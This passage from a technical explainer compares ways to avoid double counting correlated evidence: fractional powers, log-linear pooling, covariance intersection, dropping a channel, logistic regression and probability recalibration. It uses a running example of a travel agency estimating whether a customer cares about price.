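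*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) explains that an ordinary likelihood has a natural power of 1 because probabilities fix its scale. If the observer replaces the likelihood with some other measure of fit, there is no natural power, so the observer has to choose and calibrate one. This applies to the language models' 0-to-10 scores described earlier, even when there is only one remark.

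### Averaging the log-odds

Another approach is to calculate a separate posterior from each channel, q₁ and q₂, and combine them with weights that add up to one:

q(θ) ∝ q₁(θ)^w × q₂(θ)^(1 − w).

*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) describes log-linear pooling as a weighted geometric mean of probability distributions, which amounts to taking a weighted average of the log-odds. It is a form of tempering in which the channels' powers add up to one, so if both channels started from the same prior, the pool counts that prior once.

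Pooling, like the simple averages described earlier, leaves the booking and the remark at 4:1 whatever the weights. This avoids double counting but loses the added support that independent evidence should provide. Pooling can also let irrelevant evidence weaken relevant evidence. If a third channel gives even odds and all three have equal weights, the pooled odds fall from 4:1 to 2.5:1, although the observer has learned nothing against price.

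Engineers use a version of pooling when two robots or sensors exchange estimates and nobody knows how much of their information came from the same source. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced this method, covariance intersection, in 1997. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ of a single quantity, with error variances V₁ and V₂, it gives

1 / V = w / V₁ + (1 − w) / V₂

x = V × [w × x₁ / V₁ + (1 − w) × x₂ / V₂].

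Raising a bell curve to the power w keeps its centre the same and divides its variance by w. Multiplying the two new curves gives these formulas, so covariance intersection is log-linear pooling applied to bell curves.

Its main advantage is that V is never too small, whatever the correlation between the errors. The combined error varies most when the two errors are perfectly correlated, and its variance is then

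V² × [w / √V₁ + (1 − w) / √V₂]².

The square of a weighted average is never greater than the weighted average of the squares, so the squared bracket is at most w / V₁ + (1 − w) / V₂. This sum equals 1 / V, so the variance is at most V.

Covariance intersection is safe, but it gives a less precise result than it could when the estimates are independent. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. If they were independent, combining them would reduce the variance to 1/2, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the method pessimistic because it can't take advantage of independent information.

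In the earlier example, the traveller's stated limit for legroom is typically $10 off, an estimate from bookings is typically $30 off, and the errors have a correlation of 0.9. With w = 0.5, covariance intersection gives the stated limit 90% of the influence, as the naive rule does. It calculates a typical error of $13.40 for the combined estimate, while the naive rule calculates $9.50. The actual typical error is $11.80.

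*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends choosing the w that minimises a measure of the reported uncertainty, such as the sum of the variances. For a single quantity, this means relying entirely on the better estimate. The method is more useful when each channel is more accurate about a different quantity. Suppose words typically give the legroom limit to within $10 and the stopover limit to within $30, and bookings do the reverse. With w = 0.5, the observer knows both limits to within $13.40, whatever the correlation between the channels.

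*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states that the guarantee holds only if neither input's error is understated. An overconfident model of the traveller's words would therefore make the result unsafe.

The guarantee also concerns the variance of an estimate and doesn't carry over to the odds between two preferences. Among price-minded travellers, 80% book the cheapest flight and 60% say "the cheapest one", so at least 40% do both. Among comfort-minded travellers, at most 15% do both. If the true shares are 40% and 15%, the correct odds are only 2.7:1, and the pooled odds of 4:1 are too high. If instead no comfort-minded traveller does both, a traveller who does both certainly cares about price. The observer can't tell from the separate likelihoods where in this range the correct odds lie.

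### Keeping only one channel

The simplest way to avoid double counting is to drop one of the channels. If the agency ignores the remark, the booking alone gives odds of 4:1, or a probability of 0.80. If the prior and the likelihood of the booking are right, this probability is correct on average over all travellers who book the cheapest flight, however their remarks depend on their bookings.

The agency has to decide which channel to keep before it sees the evidence. If it kept whichever observation pointed most strongly to price, the probabilities would no longer be correct on average.

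It also matters which channel the agency drops. When a remark only names the flight, the booking already contains all its information. The remark can't replace the booking, though, because a quarter of those who book the cheapest flight don't say so. If the agency kept only the remarks, it would put the odds at 2.1:1 that each of these travellers cares about comfort, although four out of five of them care about price.

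Zaidi and colleagues describe Selective Bayes, a 1994 method that chooses channels automatically. It starts with none, repeatedly adds the one that most improves accuracy on the training data, and stops when any addition would reduce accuracy. Dropping a channel is equivalent to giving it a power of 0, and keeping it is equivalent to a power of 1, so the best choice of powers can never do worse than dropping channels. In their simulation with two yes-or-no observations, near-optimal powers did best throughout. Naive Bayes beat dropping one of the observations when the dependence was weak, but lost this advantage as the dependence grew.

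### Learning the weights together

Logistic regression learns all the weights at once from people whose preferences are known. For the traveller, it uses the formula

log-odds of price = b₀ + b₁ × a + b₂ × u,

where a is 1 if the traveller books the cheapest flight and u is 1 if the traveller says "the cheapest one"; otherwise they are 0. The method chooses the three numbers that make the known preferences as probable as possible. Naive Bayes has the same formula but calculates each channel's weight separately. With unlimited data and natural logarithms, the results are:

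| | b₀ | Booking, b₁ | Remark, b₂ | Odds after both | Correct odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −2.14 | 2.77 | 2.14 | 16:1 | Depends on the words |
| Logistic regression, independent words | −2.14 | 2.77 | 2.14 | 16:1 | 16:1 |
| Logistic regression, half and half | −1.58 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 7:1 | 6:1 |
| Logistic regression, words only name the flight | −1.39 | 2.77 | 0 | 4:1 | 4:1 |

In the last row, the remark gets no weight because it doesn't improve the prediction for anyone whose booking is known. In the half-and-half case, the remark is weaker evidence when the person has booked the cheapest flight than when they have booked another, and a single weight can't represent this difference. An extra term for people who both make the remark and book the cheapest flight would fix this, but the agency would then be modelling the dependence.

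The agency needs more data for this flexibility. If the words only name the flight, the estimate of b₂ will typically be off by about 1.2 with 50 customers, more than half the difference between full repetition and independence, and by about 0.4 with 500.

Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan analysed this trade-off in 2002. With unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more classification errors than naive Bayes. However, as the number of observations per person increases, the number of examples naive Bayes needs to approach its own best performance grows only logarithmically, while the number logistic regression needs may grow proportionally. Going from 20 observations per person to 1,000 would multiply the number of examples needed by about 2.3 for naive Bayes and by 50 for logistic regression. Naive Bayes can therefore do better than logistic regression on a small sample but worse on a large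 one.

As a compromise, the weighted naive Bayes of Zaidi and colleagues estimates the likelihoods by counting and learns only one weight per channel. With four yes-or-no channels and ten possible preferences, it learns four weights, while logistic regression learns 45.

### Correcting the final probability

Recalibration corrects the output of the naive calculation without changing the calculation. The observer collects cases with known answers, checks how often predictions of, say, 0.94 are correct, and replaces 0.94 with that frequency.

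The methods differ in the shape of the correction. The sigmoid that Bennett tried has two adjustable numbers. Isotonic calibration allows any curve that never falls as the naive probability rises. Beta calibration, from Kull and colleagues, is between the two, with three adjustable numbers:

corrected log-odds = a × ln p − b × ln(1 − p) + c,

where p is the naive probability, and a and b can't be negative. If the words only name the flight and data is unlimited, the best fits are:

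| Traveller | Naive | Sigmoid | Beta | Isotonic | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books the cheapest and says so | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Books the cheapest silently | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Does neither | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The sigmoid improves two of the probabilities and makes the middle one worse. Isotonic calibration is exact in this example, but Kull and colleagues warn that it tends to overfit small data sets. They found that beta calibration worked better than the sigmoid for naive Bayes. They also point out that a sigmoid applied to the probability itself can spoil probabilities that were already correct, because no setting of the curve leaves every probability unchanged. The version above avoids this problem by using log-odds.

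A cruder method, binning, sorts cases by their naive probability, divides them into groups and uses the observed frequency in each group as the corrected probability. In *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers*, Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) compared ten methods on a large contest data set and concluded that binning significantly improved the probabilities from naive Bayes.

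Carlos (2015), in *Perplexed Bayes Classifier*, raised the whole naive Bayes product, including the prior, to a single power and measured the effect on guessing whether a name is male or female. The training set had 6,354 names and the test set 1,590, with about 24 features per name. Without the power, naive Bayes was right 85% of the time but gave 93% of names a confidence above 0.9. It was right on 88% of those names and about half of the rest. Applying the power changed the confidence without changing any of the guesses.

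| Calibration error | 6 features | 12 features | 21 features | 24 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.016 | 0.093 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| With a power chosen on separate data | 0.069 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.064 |

The correction removed more than half the error when there were 12 or more features, but it made the results worse with six, where naive Bayes was already well calibrated.

Recalibration also can't make up for a poor score. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* reports that boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines, not naive Bayes, gave the best probabilities after recalibration. One reason is that people with the same score can have very different evidence. Suppose half of the travellers with naive odds of 16:1 booked a flight and then named it, while the other half gave two independent signs of caring about price. The correct probability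 is 0.80 for the first group and 0.94 for the second, but recalibration gives everyone the average, 0.87.

### Comparing the discounts

The next table compares the methods for three cases. The last two rows assume unlimited data from the same kind of customer.

| Method | Customers with known preferences | Books and says so, words only name the flight | Books and says so, independent words | Books silently, words only name the flight |
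|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct odds | | 4:1 | 16:1 | 4:1 |
| Naive product | None | 16:1 | 16:1 | 1.9:1 |
| Power of 0.5, or equal pooling | None | 4:1 | 4:1 | 1.4:1 |
| Booking only | None | 4:1 | 4:1 | 4:1 |
| Logistic regression | Hundreds | 4:1 | 16:1 | 4:1 |
| Isotonic recalibration | Hundreds | 4:1 | 16:1 | 4:1 |

"None" assumes that the agency already has the prior and the separate likelihoods. Without further data, keeping only the booking is the safest choice, though it discards everything the remark could have added. Discounting by a fixed power discards less when the dependence is partial, but it can move the odds the wrong way. For example, the silent traveller's naive odds are already too low, and the discount lowers them further.

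Weighting two observations separately cannot recover evidence that they provide only in combination. For the traveller who jokes half the time, words and tone each have a likelihood ratio of 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. Pooling, recalibration, and logistic regression without a term for the combination of words and tone also leave the odds even.

A discount learned from past customers can also go out of date. Suppose the agency's customers name the flight half the time and describe their preference the other half, so it correctly settles on a power of 0.65. It then adds the question "Which flight would you like?" to its booking form, and after that, customers only name the flight. The correct odds fall to 4:1, but the agency still calculates 6:1. To notice the change, it would need new customers whose preferences it knows.
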